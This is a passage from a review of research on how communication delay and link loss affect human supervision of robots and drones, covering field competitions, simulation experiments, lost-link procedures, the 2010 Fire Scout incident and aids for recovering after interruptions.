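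With more objects, the software would sometimes guess wrong, and the supervisor would need time to intervene. In the trials, a reach and grasp took about 25 seconds. At the longest delay, a picture of the robot starting the wrong reach would take 5 seconds to arrive and a stop command would take another 5, so the robot would spend at least 10 of its 25 seconds on the mistake. That may be acceptable for a slow reach towards a handrail, but not for a two-second action, which the robot would finish before a stop command could reach it.

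### Two competitions with bad links

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two large competitions in which teams had to cope with poor communication. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks based on a disaster at an industrial plant. The tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

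DARPA deliberately degraded the link while a robot was indoors. A connection of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout, but a much faster one for video and other sensor data worked only in bursts of about a second, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A single frame of the coarsest video in Darken and colleagues' building experiment, at about 14,000 bits, would have taken about a second and a half to send over the slow connection.

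Operators could not steer an arm by hand during a 30-second blackout, so teams generally had the robot keep its own balance and work out how to move its limbs. A person would mark the valve or door handle in a three-dimensional picture from the robot's sensors, then check and approve the planned movement. The winner, the South Korean university KAIST, completed all eight tasks in just under 45 minutes. People still did much of the recognising of objects, choosing of next steps and recovering from trouble, and operators' mistakes caused some of the robots' failures.

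The final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021, required robots to search tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Rock blocks radio signals, so DARPA did not need to cut the link itself. Robots could drop small radio relays behind them, but the most useful places to search were often beyond the last relay. Each team had only one human supervisor.

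The robots therefore had to explore without waiting for instructions. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose team tied for the top score. The robot could find its way through an unknown area, map it in three dimensions and report its progress to the base. When it was in contact, the supervisor could add waypoints to its list of tasks.

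In 2015, teams typically assigned a robot a single action, such as reaching for a valve, while in 2021 they could assign it a stretch of tunnel to explore. This suggests a large increase in neglect time, but exploring a tunnel is a different kind of task from handling tools. A robot that can map a cave for ten minutes without help may still need a person to tell it how to open a jammed door.

### When help makes things worse

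An operator with a working link has to decide whether a struggling robot needs help. Robinson and colleagues (2022) compared robots that had expert human operators with fully autonomous ones in 16 real search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, operators helped when they redirected robots to cover more ground or guided them through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

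Jiang and colleagues tested 27 people in a simulator with the same navigation software and maps based on CSIRO's field missions. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person watched a robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with and without the intervention.

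Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to recover on its own. After the experienced people's interventions, the robot covered more ground than it did alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some reduced the area covered.

The robot became stuck in three of the tunnels, and human help generally improved the outcome there. The robot did better alone in the remaining tunnel. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake.

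The differences between groups are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, and there were only five experienced operators. The finding that help can be harmful is more secure because it agrees with the results of the field missions.

Confidence was a poor predictor of how well people intervened. On a ten-point scale, the novices who answered rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8. The middle group rated theirs at 4.2 but made better interventions than the novices.

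A slow link gives operators another reason to intervene less often. Suppose a robot usually frees itself within 15 seconds of getting stuck. If an operator waits 10 seconds before sending a waypoint over a link with a 6-second delay, the waypoint will usually arrive after the robot has moved on, and may send it back. The longer the delay, the more operators should save interventions for problems the robot is unlikely to solve alone.

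Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. This would suit a poor link well, since a short request needs far fewer bits than the video an operator would have to watch to spot the trouble. But a robot can ask only about problems it can detect, and software that could recognise the wrong turn in the last tunnel would probably have avoided it.

In 2010, Prewett and colleagues concluded that automation could not replace the operator in the overall work process. Given these results, that no longer holds as a general rule, because a robot can now explore and map an unknown tunnel by itself and sometimes does better without help. Under NASA's 2012 rule, autonomy is mainly a remedy for delays of more than two seconds. That rule is now incomplete, because good enough software can be the better choice even with no delay.

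The older experiments still show how delay affects operators, who have to wait for the picture just as they did in 1963. But the crossovers they found depended on the software of the time. For tasks that software now does faster or more reliably, autonomy does better than remote control at shorter delays than those experiments suggest. How far the crossover has moved depends on the task. The robot that got stuck in three of the four tunnels in 2026 shows that using an operator can still be worth the delay on difficult ground.

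## What does delay do to one person supervising many vehicles?

An operator who steps in only when a vehicle needs help has time to supervise others. But the vehicles also have to exchange messages to share what they find and avoid duplicating work. When one vehicle is out of range of the control station, another has to relay its messages, and each relay can add delay.

### Four aircraft and a simulated operator

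Southern's MIT thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (2010), simulated one operator in charge of four unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves and had ten minutes to look for ten moving targets. When they found one, the operator identified it as friendly, hostile or unknown. The aircraft then had to track the unknown and hostile targets. An armed aircraft could attack a hostile target only while another aircraft was tracking it, and only after the operator approved the launch.

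Software at the ground station drew up a list of tasks, the operator approved or changed it, and the aircraft divided the tasks among themselves. An aircraft without a task kept searching. The software prompted the operator to review the list at regular intervals of 30 to 120 seconds.

Southern tested 126 combinations of network layout, delay and prompting interval, with 30 missions for each. The missions ran in real time and took 630 hours in total, which was far too long for volunteers, so Southern replaced the operator with a computer model.

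The model imitated 30 people who had used the same system without delay in an earlier experiment. It took 6.8 seconds on average to identify a target, 5.2 seconds to review a plan and 4.0 seconds to confirm a launch, with random variation like that of the real operators. It changed the proposed plan about a third of the time. It always identified targets correctly, because the original interface had rejected wrong answers, and it always approved a launch. But it missed some of the messages that revealed whether unknown targets were hostile, as the people had.

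With no delay, the model covered about as much ground, found about as many targets and destroyed about as many hostile ones as the people had, and chance could explain the differences. Southern had no human results under delay to compare it with. A real operator might learn to allow for delay, lose track of the situation, or approve an attack based on an old picture. The simulated operator could do none of these, so the results show how delay affects the aircraft when the operator carries on as normal.

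### How relaying multiplies delay

Southern compared three network layouts for four aircraft and a ground station. In the fully connected network, every aircraft had a direct link to the station and to every other aircraft. In the groups network, the aircraft formed two pairs. Each aircraft could reach the station and its partner directly, but messages between the pairs had to go through the station. In the ring network, the station and the aircraft each sent messages only to the next member, in one direction around the ring.

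Each link had a delay of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds, and relayed messages incurred it again at every step:

total delay = number of links × delay per link

In the ring, a message from the first aircraft to the fourth crosses three links, so a delay of 2 seconds per link becomes 6 seconds. A question and its answer together go once around the ring, whichever two members are talking. At 10 seconds per link, the five links take 50 seconds, a twelfth of the mission. In the fully connected network, the same exchange crosses two links and takes 20 seconds.

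### Searching, tracking and attacking

These are the average results for each network across all delays and prompting intervals:

| Measure | Fully connected | Groups | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Share of time that targets were tracked | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

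Delay impaired searching only slightly. With a delay of 4 seconds per link, the aircraft covered 3.2 percentage points less of the area and found 3.3 percentage points fewer of the targets than with no delay. Increasing the delay from 4 to 10 seconds made no significant difference to either measure.

Tracking kept getting worse as delay increased, by about 1.5 points for every 2 seconds added. As the delay per link rose from 0 to 10 seconds, tracking fell by about 4 points in the fully connected and groups networks and by 15 in the ring. According to one sentence in the thesis, tracking was better at 10 seconds than at 4, but the thesis's figure and table show it was worse.

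Delay affected attacks most. Averaged over the three networks, the share of hostile targets destroyed was 9.7 percentage points lower with a 4-second delay per link than with no delay, and 17.3 points lower with a 10-second delay. Performance again fell fastest in the ring network.

The groups network did about as well as the fully connected one, although it had only 12 of the 20 possible one-way links. Southern suspects this is because every aircraft in it still had a direct link to the station. The ring results fit this explanation. At 10 seconds per link, a new task took 10 seconds to reach every aircraft in the other two networks and 40 seconds in the ring, and the loss in tracking was also about four times as large in the ring. A better test would keep the number of links the same and change only which aircraft could reach the station directly.

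Delay does little harm to searching because searching needs few instructions. An aircraft whose orders are late keeps searching, and the ground it has covered still counts even if its reports arrive late. Southern suggests that the small initial loss comes from neighbouring aircraft searching the same ground because they can't coordinate quickly enough. Once the delay is too long for that coordination, further delay does little more harm.

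The aircraft could track a target without watching it continuously, as long as one of them returned before the target could have moved too far from its last known position. After each sighting, the operator had to approve another visit.

Suppose an aircraft has to see a target again within 60 seconds, and the delay is 10 seconds per link. In the fully connected network, the sighting takes 10 seconds to reach the station, the operator takes about 5 seconds to approve a new visit, and the order takes 10 seconds to reach the aircraft. That leaves about 35 seconds for the flight. In the ring, the sighting and the order together take 50 seconds, which leaves about 5 seconds for the flight after the operator's approval.

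An attack needs more approvals. News of the target has to reach the station, and the approved task has to reach the armed aircraft. When that aircraft arrives, it has to request permission to fire and wait for the answer. At 10 seconds per link, these messages take an average of 100 seconds in the ring, where they make two full circuits, and 40 seconds in the fully connected network. The operator's three decisions add only about 16 seconds. If the aircraft lose the target before the attack, the software cancels the task until they find it again.

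Dropping management by consent, in which the automation waits for the operator's approval before acting, would save time. But the study can't show what mistakes would follow, because its operator never had a reason to refuse approval.

### Does replanning more often help?

Southern expected that more frequent replanning might make up for slow communication. If so, short prompting intervals should have helped more at long delays than at short ones, but there was no significant evidence of this.

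Frequent prompts mainly shifted effort from searching to tracking. When the interval between prompts fell from 120 to 30 seconds, the aircraft spent 3.1 percentage points more of the time tracking targets, but they covered 6.4 points less of the area and found 4.4 points fewer targets. The number of hostile targets destroyed did not change significantly. The model acted on fewer messages about unknown targets at the 30-second interval, which may have hidden some benefit for attacks.

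A new plan travels over the same slow links as the old one. In the ring with 10-second links, a station that sends a plan every 30 seconds sends the second plan before the first has reached the last aircraft. Each plan may also rely on sightings that are 40 seconds old.

Frequent prompts also take up the operator's time. With a prompt every 30 seconds, a ten-minute mission includes 20 reviews, which at 5.2 seconds each take more than a sixth of the mission. Participants in the original experiment did worse with prompts every 30 seconds than every 45 or 120 seconds.

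Southern concludes that the system shields its operator from communication failures, but the experiment can't support that because the simulated operator was designed to behave the same way at every delay. Testing how delay affects an operator requires an experiment with people.

### Waiting for a swarm to settle

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) report such an experiment with 21 people in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each person guided a swarm of 40 simulated ground robots around a field of 100 by 100 metres with 40 targets. The operator could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or tell the robots to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

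The robots needed time to change heading. Each had an error in its sense of direction, so they set off at different angles. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its own heading with those of the neighbours it could sense.

Suppose three robots in a row receive an order to go north, and each robot can sense only the one next to it. At first they head 30 degrees left of north, 10 degrees right and 50 degrees right:

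| Time since the order | First robot | Middle robot | Last robot | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30° left | 10° right | 50° right | 80° |
| 2 s | 10° left | 10° right | 30° right | 40° |
| 4 s | 0° | 10° right | 20° right | 20° |
| 6 s | 5° right | 10° right | 15° right | 10° |

The robots come to agree on a heading, though it is still 10 degrees off. Each new order brings back their individual errors, and they have to reach agreement again. If the operator changes the heading every two seconds, the spread between the robots' headings never falls below 40 degrees.

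Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone to settle. It goes further than neglect tolerance because it implies that an operator can do harm by attending to the swarm too soon.

Everyone guided the swarm under three conditions: with no delay, with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The display moved each robot's symbol forward along its last known heading, by up to 20 seconds of travel. These are the averages:

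| Condition | Targets found | Commands sent | Connectedness of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well a network holds together, and higher is better. Under delay, operators sent about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, since operators who had to wait for results also gave the robots time to settle.

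Yet the delayed operators found fewer targets. Any benefit from a better-connected swarm did not make up for seeing it late. The experiment therefore supports the claim that waiting helps a swarm stay together, but is weaker evidence that waiting helps the operator find more targets. To show that, an experimenter would have to make some operators wait longer than others under the same delay.

The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the harm from delay, because results with the display did not differ significantly from those with no delay. With 21 people, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. They also don't report a direct test of whether operators did better with the display than without it.

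Operators who waited longer for the robots to agree on a heading found about as many targets as those who often told the robots to adjust their spacing. The spacing commands kept the swarm together and helped it cover more ground, but left its heading less accurate.

*Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) later formally defined the idea. According to *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, an operator choosing the right moment must be able to understand the swarm's present state and predict how a command will change it. Delay makes both harder. In the experiment, an operator who waited to see the robots agree would learn of it 10 seconds late, and the next command would take another 10 seconds to arrive. To avoid losing those 20 seconds, the operator would have to send the command before seeing that the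 swarm was ready.

Software could help with the timing of commands. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating how much a swarm would benefit from being left alone, based on the time since the last command, the accuracy of the robots' direction and how closely they stay together. If the robots made this estimate themselves, they could hold a new command until they were ready for it. An urgent command, such as one to stop, would need to bypass the wait.

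### Two operators with unequal links

Adding a second operator can reduce each operator's work, but their links may not be equally good. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) tested what happens when one operator's screen updates less often than the other's. They call the time between updates "information loss", so a screen at 2 frames per second has an information loss of half a second.

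The operators used simulated robots to push objects into a goal area. An operator could choose an object and a destination, and the robots would surround the object and push it there on their own. The operator could also send robots, individually or in groups, to particular places.

In a pilot experiment, 20 people each worked alone with gaps of 0 to 2.5 seconds between screen updates. A half-second gap did not significantly lengthen the task, but gaps of one second or more did, even though the operators could leave the detailed work to the robots. They sent about as many commands at every gap length but waited longer between them when the gaps were longer, much like drivers who move and wait.

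Two of the 20 participants stopped before finishing the tasks with the longest gaps. Another 11 continued but said that 2.5 seconds was the limit of their frustration, and the other seven said they could have coped with more.

Patel and colleagues then put the same people into ten pairs. Each pair did the task with two fast screens (updated every 0.25 seconds), with two slow ones (updated every 2.25 seconds), and twice with one of each, swapping places in between. Pairs took the least time with two fast screens, longer with one of each, and longest with two slow ones.

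In the mixed pairs, the operator with the slow screen reported more effort, less trust in the system and a poorer understanding of what the robots were doing. The partners' understanding of each other's actions did not differ significantly, probably because the gaps did not affect their conversation. On a real mission, the fault that slows an operator's screen could also interrupt the voice link.

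Patel and colleagues conclude that the person with the slow screen drops out of the control loop. The questionnaires support this, but the command counts are less clear. Across the four conditions, people sent the most commands when they had the fast screen and their partner had the slow one, and the fewest when this was reversed. However, a direct comparison of the two partners found no significant difference in the number of commands.

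Half the participants preferred the fast screen for themselves, even if that left their partner with the slow one. Five preferred to take the slow screen to spare their partner, and four preferred equal screens even if both were slow. These preferences may matter when a commander decides who gets the better link, but the experiment was too small to show whether teams work better when people get what they prefer.

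Two operators can also give the same robot conflicting orders. In the interface described in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026), the robot followed whichever order arrived last. If one operator has a slower link, that order may come from the person with older information. To prevent such conflicts, the interface lets an operator reserve a robot for a time. The experiment tested 18 pairs of people with three robots but did not vary link quality. The pairs did about equally well whether they shared one view of the mission or had separate ones. On an unreliable link, a reservation would have to expire, or the robot would stay reserved for someone who had lost contact.

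### Planning when to meet

In a cave or a large building, robots may be out of contact most of the time. One solution is to keep them close enough together that they never lose the link. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes software that does this for a group of drones while one person steers one drone, several of them or the centre of the formation, and feels forces through the control. But a group that must stay in contact can't spread out as far.

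*MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) is an algorithm for teams of one operator and several robots, all with short-range radios. It lets the robots go out of range and plans when they will meet. It sets a limit on how old the operator's information can get. If the limit is 120 seconds, anything a robot maps has to reach the operator within that time.

The robots form a ring, and each meets its two neighbours in turn. When two robots meet, they combine their maps and check whether one of them has to go back to the operator. They then divide the nearby unexplored places between them and choose their next meeting, which has to satisfy

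meeting time + travel time to the operator ≤ time limit + χ

Here χ is a time stamp, and the operator is already certain to receive everything the robots collected up to that moment. Suppose χ is 200 seconds into the mission and the limit is 120 seconds. A robot then has to bring newer information to the operator by 320 seconds. If the journey from the meeting place takes 40 seconds, the robots have to meet by 280 seconds. If exploring all the planned places would make them late, they drop some.

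An operator sometimes needs a continuous link, for example to watch live video from a robot or drive it by hand. Some robots then leave the ring and form a chain of relays between the operator and that robot, while the others keep exploring. In one simulation, forming a chain took 38 seconds on average. Afterwards, the relay robots return to the operator and rejoin the ring.

In a simulated building measuring 60 by 50 metres, with a limit of 120 seconds, the longest delay before information reached the operator was 118 seconds in one run and 115 in another. Tian and colleagues also tried the method in an office with four real robots and two operators. They set a limit of 300 seconds, and the longest delays for the two teams were 287 and 263 seconds. Each operator used a relay chain to control a robot, one to push open a door and the other to pick up a bottle and put it down.

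The limit applies only to information going to the operator. A routine instruction must wait until a robot returns, and may then have to pass from robot to robot at later meetings. Robots can also break down before they deliver their findings. In a simulation with failures, the remaining robots noticed a missing partner after waiting 30 or 60 seconds and rearranged their meetings. They still kept to the limit, but it no longer covered the failed robots.

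In simulation, a team of four robots with a limit of 160 seconds fully explored three environments when the operator could intervene. Without intervention, it explored 76% of a building, 81% of a cave and 33% of a larger indoor area.

The operator may have provided this benefit more by acting as a moving base than by exercising good judgement. The robots' top speed is one metre per second, so they can carry information no more than 160 metres in 160 seconds, and an operator who stays put limits how far they can explore. In another simulation, a single team explored only 33% of a tunnel system the same size as the large indoor area when its operator couldn't move to a new area.

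The time limits suit mapping better than tracking. A wall stays where the robot mapped it, but a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 168 metres in two minutes. In Southern's simulation, tracking got worse with a delay of only a few seconds on each link.

Tian and colleagues had people operate the system, but measured the robots' exploration and the age of the information. They did not compare a group of participants or measure operators' workload, errors or situation awareness. The tests show that the algorithm can keep the operator's information less than five minutes old. Finding out how well a person can supervise robots with information of that age would require an experiment like Walker and colleagues', but with much longer gaps between reports.

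## What happens while the link is down and when it returns?

Tian and colleagues' robots go out of contact on purpose, with a set time and place to meet again. When a link fails unexpectedly, nobody knows how long the outage will last. Until the link returns, the vehicle can only follow instructions written beforehand. The operator then has to find out what it did during the outage.

### When does a bad link count as lost?

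Links often weaken before they fail. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of large unmanned cargo aircraft by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, divides an outage into stages. If the link stays bad for a set time, the aircraft treats it as lost and changes its transponder code to 7400, which signals to air traffic controllers that its pilot can't steer it. The aircraft usually keeps to its route for a while so that controllers can clear other aircraft out of its way. Then it starts the main part of its lost-link procedure, which may be to continue, divert or hold.

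A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization sets the initial wait at 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere. At 110 knots, the cruising speed of a Predator-type drone, an aircraft covers 1.7 km in 30 seconds and 13.6 km in four minutes. A shorter wait would make the aircraft abandon its task at every brief dropout, while a longer one would let it fly farther on instructions that nobody can correct.

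### Return, circle, land or continue

Drones most often return to base, where the operator can reach them again by direct radio link. Before take-off, the operator of a Skydio X10, a small drone, can choose whether it returns or hovers, how long it waits first, and how high it flies on the way back. If the return height is set to 50 metres above the take-off point and the drone is behind a 60-metre hill, its direct path home runs into the hill unless it can detect the hill and fly around it. The X10 can plan a path around obstacles and navigate by camera without GPS, but a simpler drone may lack both abilities. A returning drone also abandons its task, and in war it may lead the enemy to its operator.

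Circling keeps the aircraft near its task, which makes sense if the dropout is short. But if a jammer caused the outage, the aircraft may be circling inside the jammed area. Circling also uses fuel or battery. A drone that is eight minutes from home with 20 minutes of battery left can wait 12 minutes at most. The equivalent for a ground robot is to stop, which uses little energy but may block the track or leave the robot in the open.

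Landing removes the risk of a mid-air collision, but the aircraft may come down on a road, in a lake or in enemy territory. The FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, asks in its guidance *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* that local agreements with air traffic control specify flight termination points, places to end a flight after link loss.

An aircraft that continues its job while the link is down may finish it, and others can easily predict its route. However, the job may no longer be needed. For example, a supply robot that continues to a position its own side has just abandoned may deliver the supplies to the enemy.

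In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively tested how some of these behaviours affect air traffic controllers. Twelve retired controllers handled simulated traffic, including one drone, in a busy part of Southern California. In different runs the drone kept its link, turned back either one minute or eight minutes after losing it, or stayed on its programmed course. In a fifth condition it made an emergency landing because of low oil pressure.

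Each run had an average of 0.60 cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The average was highest, at 0.83, when the drone turned back after one minute, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 12 controllers, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The drone also followed its procedure in every run, and its operator, working from a script, told the controllers what was happening.

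### The helicopter that didn't turn back

On 2 August 2010, controllers lost the link to a U.S. Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight over a naval airfield in Maryland, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. FlightGlobal reports that they had been in contact with it for about 75 minutes. Its lost-link procedure was to return to base, but it flew north-west instead.

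The Fire Scout helicopter travelled about 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that it was out of control for about 20 minutes. The crew regained control by switching to another ground station and turned the helicopter back when it was about 40 miles from the capital. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed.

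A lost-link procedure is hard to trust until someone has tested it, because it rarely runs in normal use and nobody can correct it when it does. The Navy found this fault on a test flight. The second ground station was also essential, but it might not have helped against a jammer near the helicopter, which could have blocked signals from both stations.

### What silence means

Lost-link behaviour mainly determines where a machine goes. Its other permitted actions depend on whether it works under management by consent or by exception.

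Suppose a fallen tree blocks the supply robot's track, and the robot announces a detour across a field. If no answer comes, a robot operating under consent stays where it is, while one operating under exception sets off after, say, 30 seconds.

The robot receives the same silence whether the operator has no objection, hasn't looked at the screen, or never got the message. Under management by consent, where the robot waits for approval, the worst result is usually lost time, although stopping can also be dangerous. Under management by exception, where the robot proceeds unless the operator objects, it may cross a field that the operator knows is mined.

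A link can also fail in only one direction. If the robot's announcement gets through but the operator's objection doesn't, the operator may believe the robot is waiting when it is already in the field. Under consent, a lost approval may leave the operator thinking that a stationary robot is on its way.

Even a working link shortens the time for a veto if it is slow:

time to decide = veto window − delay to the operator − delay back to the machine

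With a 30-second window to object and a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, the operator has 10 seconds to read the message, understand it and respond. With a delay of 15 seconds in each direction, the operator has no time to do so.

A designer could start the veto countdown only when the control unit confirms that the message is on the screen, and pause it whenever the link drops. That would protect the veto, but any rule that guarantees the operator a say also stops the robot during an outage, just as requiring the operator's consent does.

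The designer can instead choose a rule for each kind of action. Exception may be acceptable for taking a longer track, because the robot can turn back. Crossing a possible minefield calls for consent, and weapons come under separate military rules. An operator can also give consent in advance, for example by approving the field as a detour before the robot leaves. That approval still applies during an outage, but it is based only on what the operator knew when giving it.

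### Four aircraft and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested management by exception on a link that worked throughout. Twelve people, nine of them Air Force officers or in officer training, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets. Three people worked at each level of automation:

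| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested postponing targets |
| By exception | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Everyone completed one session with seven changes to the plan and another with 13. The exception group had the highest scores, and its aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busier session, it did significantly better than the active group but not significantly better than the other two. The active group did worst because the warnings led people to rearrange the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

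The high scores came with serious errors. Across all four groups, aircraft destroyed eight targets that commanders had already withdrawn, seven of them in the busier session. The manual group made the most such errors, followed by the exception group, and the two middle groups made the fewest. With eight errors and three people per group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

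Of the two groups with more errors, the manual operators gave an order to fire when they should not have, and the exception group failed to stop the software from firing. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the exception group's failure to complacency. They also cite an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002) in which management by consent worked better than management by exception, so the advantage of management by exception may depend on the task.

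The effects of an outage have to be inferred. Operators in the exception group correctly cancelled 13 automatic actions, five with the veto button and the rest by other changes to the plan. Both methods need a link. If the link had failed before the cancellations reached the aircraft, and the software had kept to its rule, all 13 actions would have gone ahead. At the other three levels, an aircraft without an order to fire would have circled its target, so an outage would have prevented the right attacks as well as the wrong ones.

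### Quiet hours

A veto also depends on someone watching the screen. Hart (2010) studied what people do when the vehicles they supervise rarely require intervention, in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Thirty people provided usable results from four-hour simulated missions, in which each supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. They worked on separate missions in groups of three in one room, with food, phones and the internet available.

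The system needed the operators' input for less than 2% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11.4% of the time (about 27 minutes). Video recordings showed that they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, and were completely distracted for 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

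Inattention did not necessarily hurt performance. People who paid more attention tended to be better at finding and destroying targets, but the relationship was weak and narrowly missed statistical significance. The best performer paid full attention to the mission 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour.

That habit worked well for a slow search but would be a poor match for a 30-second veto. Forty-two looks an hour is one every 86 seconds. If the looks were brief and evenly spaced, and no alarm sounded, about two-thirds of veto windows would open and close between looks.

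The link worked throughout Hart's study, so applying its findings to outages is also an inference. If people are distracted 44% of the time, many outages will begin while the operator isn't looking. In those cases, the operator won't remember what the vehicle was doing just before contact ended, and an alarm that signals the loss and return of contact can't provide that information.

### The first picture after an outage

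When contact returns, the operator may first see old video if the machine stored it during the gap, as Valascho and Czerniak's robot did. Even when the video is current, other parts of the display may be out of date. For example, a map can show the robot's new position among obstacles it recorded four minutes earlier. An old map, like frozen video, looks current unless the display shows its age.

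The operator then has to find out what has changed, which can be slow even on a perfect link. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, 63% of the time that aircraft spent waiting for help in the easier session, and 72% in the busier one, passed before the operator noticed that they needed it.

The cause of a change may be harder to see than the change itself. Suppose the supply robot reappears 200 metres off its route, and its video shows only an empty field. The robot may have gone round a fallen tree or started its return to base, or jamming may have thrown off its navigation. The video would look the same in each case, but the operator should leave the robot alone in the first, consider cancelling the return in the second, and stop the robot to check its position in the third.

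If the robot recorded why it left the route, a short log would be enough to distinguish between the possible explanations. Twenty entries of 100 characters come to about 16,000 bits. The slow link at DARPA's robotics finals, which ran at 9,600 bits per second, could carry that in less than two seconds.

Finally, the operator has to decide whether the plan still makes sense. Someone else may now control the robot's destination, or the delay may have made the delivery pointless. A system that stores orders sent during the outage may also deliver them all at once, and an order to turn left that made sense four minutes ago could now send the robot into a ditch. Orders should therefore expire, and a robot that has begun its lost-link behaviour should probably continue it until the operator has caught up and takes over. For aircraft, Sakakeeny and colleagues count the outage as over only when the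 pilot and air traffic control have brought the flight back to normal.

### A replay or a list of changes?

Very few experiments cut trained operators' link and measure how they recover. DARPA interrupted skilled teams' video at its robotics finals, but a competition doesn't compare ways of helping operators catch up. Researchers usually interrupt the operator instead, while the simulation continues. The operator misses what happened, much as in an outage, but the computer still has a complete record.

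In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes had 35 people, many of them members of the public, watch about 50 aircraft on a map and report important changes, such as an aircraft speeding up or turning towards their ship. In each 15-minute session, the screen went blank three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes. One or two changes happened during each 30-second gap, and five or six during each two-minute gap.

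Some participants had no aid. Others could replay the gap at 20 times normal speed, so that two minutes took six seconds. A third group had a list that recorded the time and nature of each change, and clicking on an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. These are the average times to report a change, not counting the time when the screen was blank:

| Aid | Change while watching | Change during a gap |
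|---|---|---|
| None | 17 s | 23 s |
| Replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| List of changes | 1 s | 10 s |

Overall, people with the list responded 57% faster than people with no aid, and they missed no changes. People with replay responded more slowly than those with no aid and reported only half of the changes. They still used replay more than 30 times per session, apparently without noticing that it didn't help.

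Results from two other groups help explain why the list worked. One group saw red markers on the aircraft that had changed, but no description of the change. These people missed few changes but made the most errors, because they often had to guess what had happened. The other group saw the markers only during a replay and missed more changes than people whose markers stayed on the map.

The list benefited from software that detected every important change. A real system would miss some, and an operator who relied on the list might not look for them. Participants also heard a warning ten seconds before the screen came back, which a real link would not provide.

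Scott, Mercier and colleagues, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested replay under more favorable conditions. Nine students supervised four simulated aircraft for 35 minutes. They had to leave six times, for about two minutes each time, to do a map-search task in the next room. Some had a timeline with a bookmark for each event, and clicking a bookmark showed the map at that moment. Others had the same timeline and could also replay any period at about ten times normal speed. The rest had neither aid.

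Students with either aid noticed 90% of the events, compared with 75% for those without, but they did not recover significantly faster. They tended to be slower when the right response was obvious, probably because they checked the timeline first. They tended to be quicker when the decision was harder, especially with bookmarks alone, since they could jump straight to an event.

All participants also had a written message history with critical events in red, so those without replay could still review what had happened. Scott and colleagues suggest that St. John and colleagues' replay did badly partly because it didn't highlight events, but one of its two versions did highlight them and still did worse than a list. Bookmarks may have worked better because they also formed a list.

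After a real outage, the control unit has no recording of the gap, so the machine has to send the missing information, either as video or as a list of changes. Two minutes of video at Darken and colleagues' lowest data rate is 2.4 million bits, which would take more than four minutes to send at 9,600 bits per second and would compete with the live video for bandwidth throughout. A list of changes would take only a second or two to send, but it could include only what the machine itself had detected.

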